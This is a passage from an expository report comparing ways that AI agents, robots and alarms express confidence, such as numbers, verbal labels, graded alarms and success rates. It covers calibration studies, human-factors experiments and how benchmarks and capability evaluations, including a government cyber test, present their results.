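Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, found a similar order on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. The models' internal probabilities for the answer options were best calibrated, followed by agreement between repeated answers, then verbal expressions of confidence, then stated numbers. To convert words into probabilities, the researchers asked native speakers what range each expression suggested. The average range was 22 to 29 percentage points wide, depending on the language, so even a well-calibrated phrase can leave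 a reader unsure whether the chance is 65 or 90 percent. Speakers of different languages also disagreed, and Japanese speakers gave lower probabilities to expressions of high confidence than the others did.

An agent's answers in different forms may also contradict each other. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models for a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a decision to answer or pass. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass earned nothing. By the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues discussed earlier, a model should then answer only if its chance of being right is above two thirds. The models stated a confidence of 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, but passed in 27 percent of those. The rank correlation, which would be 1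 if two forms put the questions in the same order, was 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and decisions, and −0.07 between numbers and decisions.

Larger models may be more consistent, as *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that their confidence changes less when the request is reworded. Small models' stated confidence also varies little from answer to answer, which leaves little to compare. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time when simply asked for a percentage.

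Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested larger models and found a closer link between confidence and decisions. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence, using either a number from 0 to 100 or one of ten labels. Later it decided whether to show its answer to a user or say that it didn't know. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives a scale of this kind, from "No chance" for 0 to 10 percent to "Almost certain" for 90 to 100 percent, so each label stands for a range of probabilities.

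For four models that answered without a reasoning step, these were the results on two sets of questions:

| Report | AUROC for whether the answer was right | Median advantage in predicting the later decision |
|---|---|---|
| Internal probability | 0.62–0.80 | 0.02 |
| Ten labels | 0.53–0.65 | 0.13 |
| Number from 0 to 100 | 0.51–0.68 | 0.20 |

The last column shows how much higher the AUROC was for the later decision than for correctness. Stated confidence was a better guide to whether the model would stand by its answer than to whether the answer was right. This fits the contract experiment described earlier, in which stated probabilities predicted nearly all of the models' decisions but were far too high. An operator who receives both a "yes" and a high stated probability from such a model should not treat the probability as independent support for the "yes".

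Across these studies, stated confidence tends to cluster near the top of the scale. In one extreme case, Gemma 4 31B stated a confidence of 100 for more than 98 percent of its answers on one of Kumaran's question sets. Internal probabilities or repeated answers also generally contain more information about correctness in these studies than stated confidence does. However, internal probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models, and only one of CATWAY's six configurations provided usable ones.

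In the two studies that compared calibration error directly, it was lower for reports in words than for reports in numbers, but Kumaran's results show no clear advantage for either form in separating right answers from wrong ones.

Repeated answers did well in these studies but caused trouble for CATWAY, and the results from Ghosh and colleagues help explain why. On the 842 questions for which they had all the reports they wanted to compare, the models were right only 28 percent of the time. Agreement between ten answers had about twice the resolution of the five labels, meaning it better separated easy questions from hard ones. Its Brier score was also better, 0.147 against 0.171, although its ECE was worse. Repeated answers can provide a graded report only when they vary, and CATWAY's models usually repeated the same judgement ten times.

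### How many steps a confidence scale should have

Dai and Wang asked models to rate their confidence on five scales, all starting at 0. They measured efficiency, which compares how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones with how well the model does on the questions themselves. An efficiency of 1 means that the ratings lose no information. The table averages efficiency over seven models and ECE over six:

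| Scale | Possible ratings | Efficiency | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 6 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| 0–10 | 11 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| 0–20 | 21 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| 0–50 | 51 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| 0–100 | 101 | 0.76 | 0.13 |

Every model had its highest efficiency on the scale from 0 to 20, though sometimes only by a small margin. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 0.95 on this scale and 0.92 on the usual scale from 0 to 100. More steps didn't help because the models barely used them. On the scale from 0 to 100, each of the six main models gave only 15 to 28 different ratings, mostly round numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 68 percent of its answers at exactly 100, and 79 percent of those answers were right.

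The short scales may look weaker than they are because of how Dai and Wang measured efficiency. They divided the ratings into high and low, with one of their two cut-offs at 90 percent of the scale. Only the top rating is above that cut-off on the 0 to 5 and 0 to 10 scales, while both 19 and 20 are above it on the 0 to 20 scale. But the ECE, which doesn't depend on this cut-off, is also best for the 0 to 20 scale and worst for the 0 to 5 scale.

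Changing the ends of the scale didn't make models spread their ratings out. When the lowest rating was 60 instead of 0, the ratings still clustered near 100, and efficiency fell for all six main models. On an unusual scale from 3 to 38, up to 21 percent of a model's ratings were clearly outside the permitted range.

Research cited by Dai and Wang finds that five to seven categories work best for people filling in questionnaires. But an agent's rating doesn't have to use the same scale as its operator's display. A program can collect a rating from 0 to 20, correct it against past results and show the operator one of five levels, while keeping the finer number for decisions that need it.

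## Experiments on how people use the reports

An accurate report can still lead to a bad decision if the reader misunderstands or ignores it. Researchers have tested how often this happens by giving people different reports about similar machines and recording what they do next.

### A robot that rates its chances before it drives

An online study by Conlon and colleagues used the verbal levels discussed earlier, from "very bad" to "very good" confidence. In it, 155 people took simulated robots across a grid to a goal. They could drive by hand or let the robot drive itself, switching between the two at any time, or they could abort the mission. Driving into a crater ended the mission in failure, and people couldn't see most craters in advance because the map showed only the robot's immediate surroundings and the places it had already explored.

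Each person carried out about eight missions, some with the robot's report shown above the map and some without. One group received informed reports, which the robot calculated by simulating the mission. For the other group, the software picked one of the five levels at random. The researchers also varied how well the robots drove. Some always followed their best plan, while others chose a random action half the time. Participants didn't know which kind of report or driver they had.

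Missions with informed reports failed significantly less often than missions without reports, and people aborted more missions when they had a report. The paper calls the effect moderate and gives a Cramér's V (a measure of association between 0 and 1) of 0.22. But its test statistic of 19.8 for 904 missions gives √(19.8/904) = 0.15, a rather small effect. The test also treats all missions as independent, although each person contributed several.

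Aborting more missions can be an improvement. People started each mission with 5 bonus points and lost all 5 for a crash, 3 for an abort and 0.1 for each manual move. Aborting therefore saved 2 points if the robot would have crashed, but lost 3 if it would have completed the mission alone.

These point values also imply a threshold for relying on the robot. If the goal is 30 moves away, driving there by hand loses 3 points, the same as aborting, and leaves 2. A robot that does all the driving and succeeds with probability p earns 5p points on average, so relying on it is better if p is above 0.4.

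As far as these results can show, participants reduced the five report levels to a yes or no. The researchers measured how control was split between person and robot, and found significant differences only between the two lowest levels and the three highest. People drove more themselves after "bad" or "very bad", and left more to the robot after "fair", "good" or "very good". Since "fair" stood for an even chance, the change in behavior came about where one would expect from the payments.

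Conlon and colleagues used random reports to test whether people would notice that a report was worthless. They saw a tendency to follow the reports regardless of their accuracy, so a robot that assesses itself poorly could lead its operator into a crater. The random condition could also have shown whether informed reports prevented failures through their content or just by making people more careful, but the statistical test for failures compared only informed reports with no reports.

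The informed reports may also have been wrong for some robots. The paper describes simulating the robot's best plan, apparently even for robots that took random actions half the time. If so, the reports for those robots would have been overconfident, and reports that matched their actual driving might have prevented more failures.

People rated the robots' capability and reliability slightly higher with informed reports than with none, but neither difference was significant. Good driving raised the same ratings by at least one standard deviation, so watching the robot drive affected trust far more than reading its forecast. *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) reports a clearer benefit. In its online navigation study, self-assessments improved performance, helped people choose when to rely on the robot, and increased trust.

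### Success rates and descriptions of failure

A household robot can fail in many ways, unlike the robots in these missions, which had one obvious way to fail. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines what people want to know before they let such a robot attempt something new. The researchers recruited 112 people online and excluded 11. They mostly used real data from published tests of robot arms on 16 kitchen tasks.

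For each task, participants saw a picture of the robot and some combination of four pieces of information:

- the robot's estimated success rate on this task
- its most likely way of failing
- its past success rate on a similar task
- a past failure on a similar task

The "estimates" were real test results that the researchers presented as the robot's own forecasts, so they were probably more accurate than a real robot's forecasts would be. After answering questions about the robot, participants watched a video of it succeeding or failing. The researchers chose the video at random, with the chance of showing a success equal to the real success rate.

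Each piece of information made people feel better informed, but the success rates had noticeably larger effects than the failure descriptions. People also felt more comfortable with a robot that had high success rates, while failure descriptions didn't increase comfort. Yet when the researchers asked afterwards what had been useful, 63 percent agreed or strongly agreed that the estimated failure was, and 71 percent that the past failure was, compared with 79 and 84 percent for the two success rates.

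People's comfort is a poor measure of how good a failure description is, because an accurate description should sometimes make them less comfortable. A robot's owner has reason to worry if it may drop a can on a tile floor, but little reason if it may stop with the can still in its gripper. Averaging responses across mild and serious failures could hide both reactions.

A description can also support a different decision than a probability does. Sheidlower and colleagues give the example of a robot putting away a vase. An owner who sees a low success rate knows to watch the robot, but an owner who is warned that the robot may drop the vase also knows to be ready to catch it.

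The study's descriptions covered only the most likely failure, so they would omit a rare but serious one. A user deciding whether to supervise the robot needs to know how likely and how serious each kind of failure is. Sheidlower and colleagues recommend that evaluators report both common and worst-case failures.

People didn't always interpret the success rates well. The researchers counted "agree" or "strongly agree" with a statement of confidence in the robot as a prediction of success, and any other answer as a prediction of failure. Only the estimated success rate significantly improved these predictions, and with it people were right 61.9 percent of the time. The robots succeeded about 66 percent of the time on average, so someone who always predicted success would have been right slightly more often. Counting neutral answers as predictions of failure probably understates people's accuracy.

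When participants were most confident of success, the estimates they had seen averaged only about 76 percent. Some described their own thresholds, and one said that an estimate below 70 percent "felt iffy". Like the people steering robots around craters, they turned a graded report into a yes or no, but each could choose the threshold.

Fourteen passers-by took part in a second study in a university lobby, where a robot arm repeatedly tried to put soup cans on a shelf. Most rated all four kinds of information as useful. There were no significant differences between the four, but a group this small could reveal only large differences. Several people asked about speed, space or possible damage, which a success rate doesn't cover. Neither study compared people who were given a yes or no with people who were given a probability or a grade.

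### Two-state and graded alarms

Research on industrial alarms comes closer to that comparison. A two-state alarm shows green or red. A likelihood alarm, which Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed in 1988, adds one or more warnings for faults that are possible but less certain. Their experiment found a benefit under high workload, but Wiczorek and Manzey point out in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* that it had only four participants.

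Wiczorek and Manzey had 60 people run a simulated chemical plant. Participants calculated orders for chemicals while an alarm system assessed a new container every eight seconds. Of 100 containers, 30 were faulty. The two-state alarm turned red for 68 containers, of which 29 were faulty. The likelihood alarm divided the same 68 into 16 red alarms, 14 of them correct, and 52 amber warnings, 15 of them correct.

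Half of the participants had to decide whether to repair a container from the light alone. With the two-state alarm, they repaired about two thirds of the containers that set it off. With the likelihood alarm, they repaired 99 percent after a red light and 31 percent after an amber one, and made significantly fewer wrong decisions. They also trusted the likelihood alarm more, perhaps because an amber light meant only that a fault was possible, so it didn't seem wrong when there was no fault.

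The other participants could inspect a container before deciding. Those with the two-state alarm inspected 92 percent of the containers it flagged. Those with the likelihood alarm inspected 92 percent after an amber light but only 37 percent after a red one. That works out to about 54 inspections per 100 containers, compared with 63 for the two-state group. Both groups made equally few mistakes, but the likelihood group completed more orders. Inspection was quick and removed all doubt, which is rarely true in a real plant.

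Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, added a four-state alarm and allowed no inspections. After a practice round, they told their 44 students how often each light was correct:

| Alarm | Light | Containers | Share faulty | Containers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two states | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three states | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
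| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four states | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Students made the fewest wrong decisions with four states and the most with two. They improved by making fewer unnecessary repairs. They didn't miss significantly fewer faults, and the number of orders they completed didn't change.

Students lost 2 points for each missed fault or unnecessary repair, so the best rule was to repair a container only if it was more likely than not to be faulty. Someone following this rule would have ignored every alert from the two-state alarm and made 30 mistakes per 100 containers. With three or four states, they would have repaired only after red lights and made 18. The students' repairs imply about 36 mistakes per 100 containers with two states, 23 with three and 19 with four, assuming that their choices among containers of the same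 colour were unrelated to which ones were faulty.

The fourth state was therefore of no value to an ideal decision-maker, because an amber light left the odds exactly even. But it did help the students. They had repaired some of the yellow containers in the three-state version, and they almost entirely stopped doing so once the least likely faults had their own colour.

### A stricter yes or no

The students treated yellow much like green, and mostly treated amber like red. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) tested whether a two-state alarm could do the same job as the four-state version if it turned red only for containers that would get a red or amber light in that version. This changes the alarm's threshold without adding information. They assigned 60 students to this stricter alarm, the original two-state alarm, or a version with three or four states, and analysed results from 59.

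Students and the stricter alarm together separated faulty containers from intact ones significantly better than students did with any other system. They also missed the fewest faults, even though the stricter alarm itself misses more faults than the others. But its red lights were correct 69 percent of the time, and students obeyed them. Every student with this alarm made the same number of each kind of mistake. Students with the original alarm ignored many of its red lights, including correct ones, an effect known as "cry wolf".

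According to the counts in the table, obeying the stricter alarm leads to 11 unnecessary repairs and 7 missed faults, or 18 mistakes in total. No rule based on the four colours can make fewer mistakes. A binary assertion with a suitable threshold gave these users all the information they needed, and they didn't have to work out what to do with each colour.

Other results on graded alarms are mixed. Bustamante and Bliss (2005) found that likelihood alarms led people to respond more often to true alarms and less often to false ones, particularly under high workload. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found no benefit from three levels over two when student pilots watched for other aircraft during a tracking task. Wiczorek and Manzey question whether that system was a likelihood alarm, since its levels indicated the distance between aircraft.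 Even in the study by Zirk and colleagues, the three-state alarm was not significantly better than the original two-state one. These experiments had about 15 people per group, so their results can easily differ by chance.

### What rounding does to forecasts

Alarm users had a few seconds for each decision. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) studied people who had much longer. The data came from a forecasting tournament in which 1,832 volunteers made 888,328 forecasts on 380 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. The researchers rounded each forecast to the middle of a category and calculated how much worse its Brier score became.

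Two categories correspond to phrases such as "we judge that", which imply only that something is likely. Three correspond to low, moderate and high confidence, and seven to a scale of phrases such as "very unlikely" and "even chance". These were the average increases in the Brier score:

| Forecasters | Original score | Seven equal categories | Three | Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
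| Trained, working in groups | 0.136 | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Superforecasters were the top 2 percent of performers each year. Their losses look enormous partly because even a small increase is a large percentage of a tiny score. Someone who gives a 98 percent chance to an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 93 percent, the middle of the top category, raises the score to about 0.005, which is nearly 13 times as high but still small. But the difference would matter to the user described earlier, who supervises a robot whenever its chance of success is below 95 percent.

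Where the categories begin and end can matter as much as how many there are. US intelligence guidelines also use seven categories, but the lowest covers only probabilities up to 5 percent and the highest only those of at least 95 percent. With these categories, the superforecasters' average loss fell from 40.4 to 6.1 percent.

Rounding sometimes helped ordinary forecasters. When the researchers rounded these forecasters' most extreme forecasts to the middle of the outer categories, the median Brier score improved slightly. The logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, also improved on average. These forecasters had been overconfident, and rounding made their forecasts less extreme. It could also temper an overconfident agent's estimates, though less precisely than the corrections described earlier.

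The tournament measured what a report could convey but did not test how readers would use it. All the forecasters gave numbers, which the researchers rounded afterwards. A reader of "very likely" may not assume the middle of the category, so real verbal reports could lose more accuracy than the rounded forecasts did.

### Numbers and words

Friedman and colleagues recount that before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance of success at about 30 percent. Their written report to President Kennedy called it "a fair chance". The general who wrote it expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable. The simulated robots in the crater study used "fair" differently again, to mean an even chance.

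*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments on how numerical probabilities affect the judgments of national security professionals. Those who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information, which counts against the common worry that numbers make decision-makers reckless. But when the professionals estimated the probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were poor at estimating.

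A language model showed a similar pattern in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026). In situations that called for uncertainty, it expressed certainty 14 percent of the time in words and 80 percent of the time on a numerical scale. An operator might therefore get a better report by asking such a model for words, even if people generally understand numbers better. The operator could then use past results to convert the words into numbers.

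Recent experiments confirm that showing people an AI's confidence influences them, but the effects on their decisions are less encouraging. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people rated an AI's accuracy higher after using a version that displayed numerical confidence, but their satisfaction hardly changed. The display also showed an estimate of the user's own performance, so the AI's confidence may not explain the whole effect. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people were more confident in their own decisions when the AI was more certain, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

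People may also make little use of a number that describes the AI's overall record. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were told that an AI had been right about 76 percent of the time. Seeing its answers raised their accuracy substantially, but only to 49.8 percent. If the AI performed as usual on these questions, copying all its answers would have given them about 76 percent. Participants who were initially more confident in their own answer were less likely to switch when the AI disagreed. The study's test statistics imply that it had only about 27 participants.

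People may find a record they see for themselves more persuasive than a report. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which an AI's observed accuracy had a stronger effect on whether people accepted its answers than its stated confidence did. This agrees with the crater study, where good driving raised trust much more than reports did. The same review describes evidence that hedged answers made people less likely to accept an AI's advice but no more accurate. A vague warning can make people rely less on right answers as well as wrong ones.

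Uncertainty can also be shown for different parts of an answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared displays of uncertainty for a whole answer, for the relations it stated, and for its individual tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model produces. Token-level displays made people agree with the AI more often but didn't help them detect errors. Relation-level displays didn't make people agree more often, but they led people to do fewer web searches and open fewer links, even though detailed displays are meant to guide such checking.

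These AI studies vary whether or where uncertainty appears, so they don't show whether the same confidence works better as a number or as a word.

### When simple or fine reports work better

The strict two-state alarm did well partly because both kinds of mistake cost the same. Suppose a missed fault costs ten times as much as an unnecessary repair. Per 100 containers, obeying the strict alarm would miss 7 faults and cause 11 unnecessary repairs, for a total cost equal to 81 unnecessary repairs. Obeying the original alarm would miss one fault and cause 39 unnecessary repairs, for a total of 49. But if people ignored 30 of its 68 alerts, as the students did, they would miss about 14 faults and the total would rise to about 160. Higher stakes would probably make people respond more often, so a designer would need to test how often they respond before choosing a threshold.

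Zirk and colleagues doubt that designers will deliberately build alarms that miss more faults, since others could hold them responsible for the consequences. They suggest the four-state alarm as a compromise, which still warns of unlikely faults so that people can investigate them if they have time.

A simple report is therefore most useful when people must act within seconds, have other work to do, and would all face similar consequences from a mistake. It has to be right often enough for people to keep acting on it. Because people tend to follow even random reports, a badly chosen threshold is dangerous.

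Finer reports are more useful when users have time to think, or when their costs differ. A plant with cheap repairs could act on every amber light, while one with expensive repairs could act only on red. Finer reports also help people decide what to inspect. In the chemical plant, the likelihood alarm saved about nine inspections per 100 containers.

The quality of the assessments limits how much detail is worth showing. Rounding forecasts to seven equal categories barely reduced the accuracy of untrained forecasters but considerably reduced that of superforecasters. Many of the language-model agents discussed earlier gave estimates that barely distinguished their successes from their failures, so an operator would lose little if those estimates were shown as a few broad levels. A robot that can reliably distinguish a 93 percent chance from a 98 percent chance should report the difference,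 at least to users whose decisions depend on it.

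## What published evaluations of released AI systems report

Companies and public institutes describe released AI systems with success rates, graded scores, yes-or-no verdicts and risk categories. None of the publishers discussed here tested its chosen form of assessment against another, so their evaluations show current practice but not which form works best.

### Right once or right every time

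*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 language models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right consistently. Both figures are success rates and differ only in the performance standard.

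The questions come in 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants. Each model answered every question six times. The stricter figure estimates the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. If c of the six answers to a question are correct, the chance that four of them picked at random are all correct is

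C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to pick four things from n. One wrong answer in six lowers this from 1 to 5/15, or one third. The family's score is the product of its four questions' scores. A model that gives 23 correct answers out of 24 therefore has a single-try rate of 96 percent on that family and a consistency score of 33 percent.

Over the whole test, the gap between the two figures depends on whether a model's errors fall on the same questions. For a model that is right on 97 percent of single tries, the consistency score could be any of these:

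| How the errors are distributed | Chance of 16 correct answers |
|---|---|
| Each try fails independently | 0.97¹⁶ = 61% |
| The model always fails the same 3 percent of questions, scattered at random | 0.97⁴ = 89% |
| The model always fails every question in the same 3 percent of families | 97% |

The actual average of 86 percent is close to the second row. The best models mostly fail the same questions on repeated attempts, and Kelly and colleagues found that failing one question only weakly predicts failing its variants. GPT-6.2 Astra is an extreme case. Requiring four correct answers to the same question instead of one lowers its score only from 97.8 to 97.5 percent, while requiring the variants as well lowers it to 92.4 percent.

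Weaker agents can be just as consistent from run to run. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks, and 19.5 percent of the runs succeeded. If every run had independently had that chance of success, the agent would have failed all eight runs on about 23 tasks and passed all eight on none. Instead, it failed all eight on 83 tasks and passed all eight on 10. For most of the tasks, then, a yes or no describes the agent better than a 19.5 percent chance of success does.

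Someone who asks a model one easy question needs the single-try rate, while the consistency score suits someone who will ask much the same thing many times and can't accept an error. Neither directly measures how often a model would complete a job with 16 unrelated steps. If each step were a new question drawn at random from this test, a model with a 97 percent single-try rate would get all 16 right only 61 percent of the time.

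The scores also depend on choices not mentioned in the headline. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had previously got wrong, so everyday questions would probably produce fewer errors. They also counted refusals as failures. Counting refusals and other missing answers as correct would raise Claude Opus 5.5's consistency score from 63 to 67 percent. The published figures are for the highest reasoning effort tested. At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra's single-try rate is 3 points lower, but its consistency score is 18 points lower.

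People answered 91 percent of the original questions correctly on a single try, below the best models' rate. The study didn't test people repeatedly or on the variants, so it has no human figure to compare with the 86 percent.

### Whether a maintainer would merge the code

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tests whether coding agents can write changes that the maintainers of open-source projects would merge, meaning accept into the project. The question calls for a yes or no, but the headline score mixes a yes or no with a grade. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, explain the method, which the new version largely keeps. For each task, a maintainer writes a list of criteria and marks some of them as blockers, which would stop the merge. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. A change that passes them all earns a weighted share of the criteria it meets,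 including less critical ones such as readability. The average score is therefore

score = pass rate × average credit of the changes that pass.

Claude Opus 5.5 led with a score of 45.5 percent when Cognition published the benchmark in October. From that score alone, a reader can infer only that the model's pass rate was at least 45.5 percent. If its passing changes earned 85 percent of the available credit on average, its pass rate was about 54 percent.

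Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4 percent on the hardest tasks in the first version, which means that maintainers would reject at most 86.6 percent of its changes. The software company Hyrax (2026) misread 86.6 percent as the actual rejection rate. The first version also reported a separate pass rate, which directly measures how many changes maintainers would accept.

Partial credit for failed changes would distinguish a near miss from a useless attempt. In one task, an agent had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long warning and the old method for the rest. The program behaved correctly, but the change failed a blocker because a later edit to the function could have split the warnings up. It scored zero, the same as an empty submission. That score is enough for a maintainer who only wants to know whether to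 merge the change, but one willing to ask for a small correction would want to know how close it came to passing.

An all-or-nothing rule also makes scores very sensitive to the number of blockers. Suppose one agent meets each blocker with probability 0.95 and another with probability 0.90, independently:

| | Stronger agent | Weaker agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of blockers met | 95% | 90% |
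| Passes all of 10 blockers | 60% | 35% |
| Passes all of 14 blockers | 49% | 23% |

FrontierCode 2.0 has 43 percent more blockers than version 1.1. Opus 5.5's score fell from 54.6 percent on version 1.1 to 45.5 percent on 2.0, and Kimi K3's fell from 44.2 to 17.7 percent. The added blockers are only part of the reason for these drops, because the tasks also became larger and more varied.

A wider gap between scores isn't necessarily easier to detect, although Cognition presents the wider spread under the all-or-nothing rule as an advantage. With 10 blockers, the two agents in the table differ by 25 points under that rule and by 5 points with partial credit. But all-or-nothing results vary much more from run to run, so establishing the difference would take about 36 percent more runs than with partial credit. The advantage of partial credit would be smaller if blockers tended to fail together.

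Maintainers wrote the criteria, but automated tests and language models apply them, so a pass is a prediction that a maintainer would merge the change. The benchmark's standard may be stricter than the projects' own. In 80 percent of the tasks, the benchmark's reference solution differs from the change the project received, and Cognition says its reviews often found cases that the original changes had overlooked.

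### The length of task an agent can do

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports the length of task at which an agent is predicted to succeed with a chosen probability. This reverses the usual calculation, which starts with a task and finds the probability of success. The same reversal gave the shortest delivery time that each robot could meet with probability θ. The length of a task is the time a human expert needs, and the agent is usually several times faster.

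METR runs each agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the results. With t for the human time, the curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where h is the 50 percent horizon and b sets how steeply success declines as tasks get longer.

In February 2026, METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50 percent and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80 percent. These two points make b about 0.53, which gives the horizon for any other probability:

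| Probability of success | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 14 hours 30 minutes |
| 75% | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 80% | 1 hour 3 minutes |
| 95% | 3 minutes |
| 99% | 9 seconds |

The same results could therefore support a headline about two working days or one about an hour. The two users deciding whether to supervise a robot needed a 75 percent and a 95 percent chance of success, respectively. With the same costs, the first could leave this agent unsupervised on tasks that take almost two hours, and the second on tasks that take three minutes.

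METR publishes only the 50 and 80 percent figures. It says measuring a 99 percent horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. If 1 percent of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent could not exceed 99 percent. The bottom rows of the table extend the curve well beyond what METR considers measurable, so they only illustrate how fast the horizon shrinks. In March, METR corrected a fitting error that had affected its measurements, so the February figures are approximate.

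The choice of probability also affects the apparent rate of progress. In March 2023, GPT-4 had horizons of about 4 minutes at 50 percent and 37 seconds at 80 percent. By February 2026, the best model's 50 percent horizon was about 220 times as long and its 80 percent horizon about 100 times as long. The 50 percent horizon had therefore doubled nearly eight times and the 80 percent horizon nearly seven times, which fits METR's description of the two trends as very similar.

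In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR (2026) had already noted that the suite has relatively few tasks that the latest models fail. For these models, the point where the curve falls to 50 percent depends on very few tasks. The 80 percent horizon is shorter, so the evidence for it is probably better.

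Even a well-measured 50 percent success rate can reflect different patterns of success across tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50 percent horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of success on each of the mixed tasks was one half, a second attempt would raise the share of tasks it solved from 50 to 58 percent, compared with 75 percent if it had that chance on every task.

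The horizon also depends on what counts as success. METR's tasks are self-contained, and programs score them. METR later found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole. The human times come from skilled contractors new to the project, so a two-hour task might take less time for someone who knows the code.

### From repeated trials to a risk category

A risk category is a quality level that developers use to decide which safeguards to apply. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every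 attempt. The institute said the results support OpenAI's view that both newer models meet its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, which is above "High".

The word "completed" excludes GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt, which an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). This hardly affects the conclusion, because the 95 percent lower limit for the success rate is about 74 percent with 12 successes in 12 runs and about 72 percent with 11 in 11.

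These limits apply only to this network under these conditions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the model's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. In the terms introduced at the start, the trials show that the models are proficient "at" one task, but not how they would do "across" many networks.

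OpenAI's "Critical" category is broader than this result. A model reaches it if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a general goal. The definition doesn't specify how often the model must succeed or how many systems count as "many". Twelve successes on one simulated network support the second condition much more directly than the first.

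That support depends on whether the network was "hardened" in OpenAI's sense. The institute gave it stronger security than the networks in its earlier tests and did not plant a way in. But the security company Irregular, which tested GPT-6 Astra separately, concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". Both findings can be true if the two organisations differ on what counts as hardened. A reader who sees only "Critical" can't tell what OpenAI counts as hardened. The label also combines skills at which the model's performance varies widely. In Irregular's tests of individual skills, the model averaged 100 percent on two kinds of challenge and 52 percent on evading detection.

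A task may be reported as "solved" whether the model succeeds every time or only three times in ten. The institute had earlier described Claude Mythos Preview as the first model to complete a simulated attack on a weaker network. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, that version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version in 6.

The looser use is reasonable for judging danger, because an attacker can often try again. If each independent attempt has a 30 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 83 percent, which is the figure that matters to someone defending a network. A user who depends on the agent needs it to succeed repeatedly, and the chance of four successes in a row is below 1 percent. This is why Kelly and colleagues require every answer to be right.

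The wording of a category also changes what it means. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical level. That statement can be true even if the model is probably below the threshold, and it can still justify precautions that impose a small burden compared with the harm they would prevent. OpenAI later said that the models meet the threshold, which is a positive claim that needs much stronger evidence.

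### A coding agent that shows its confidence

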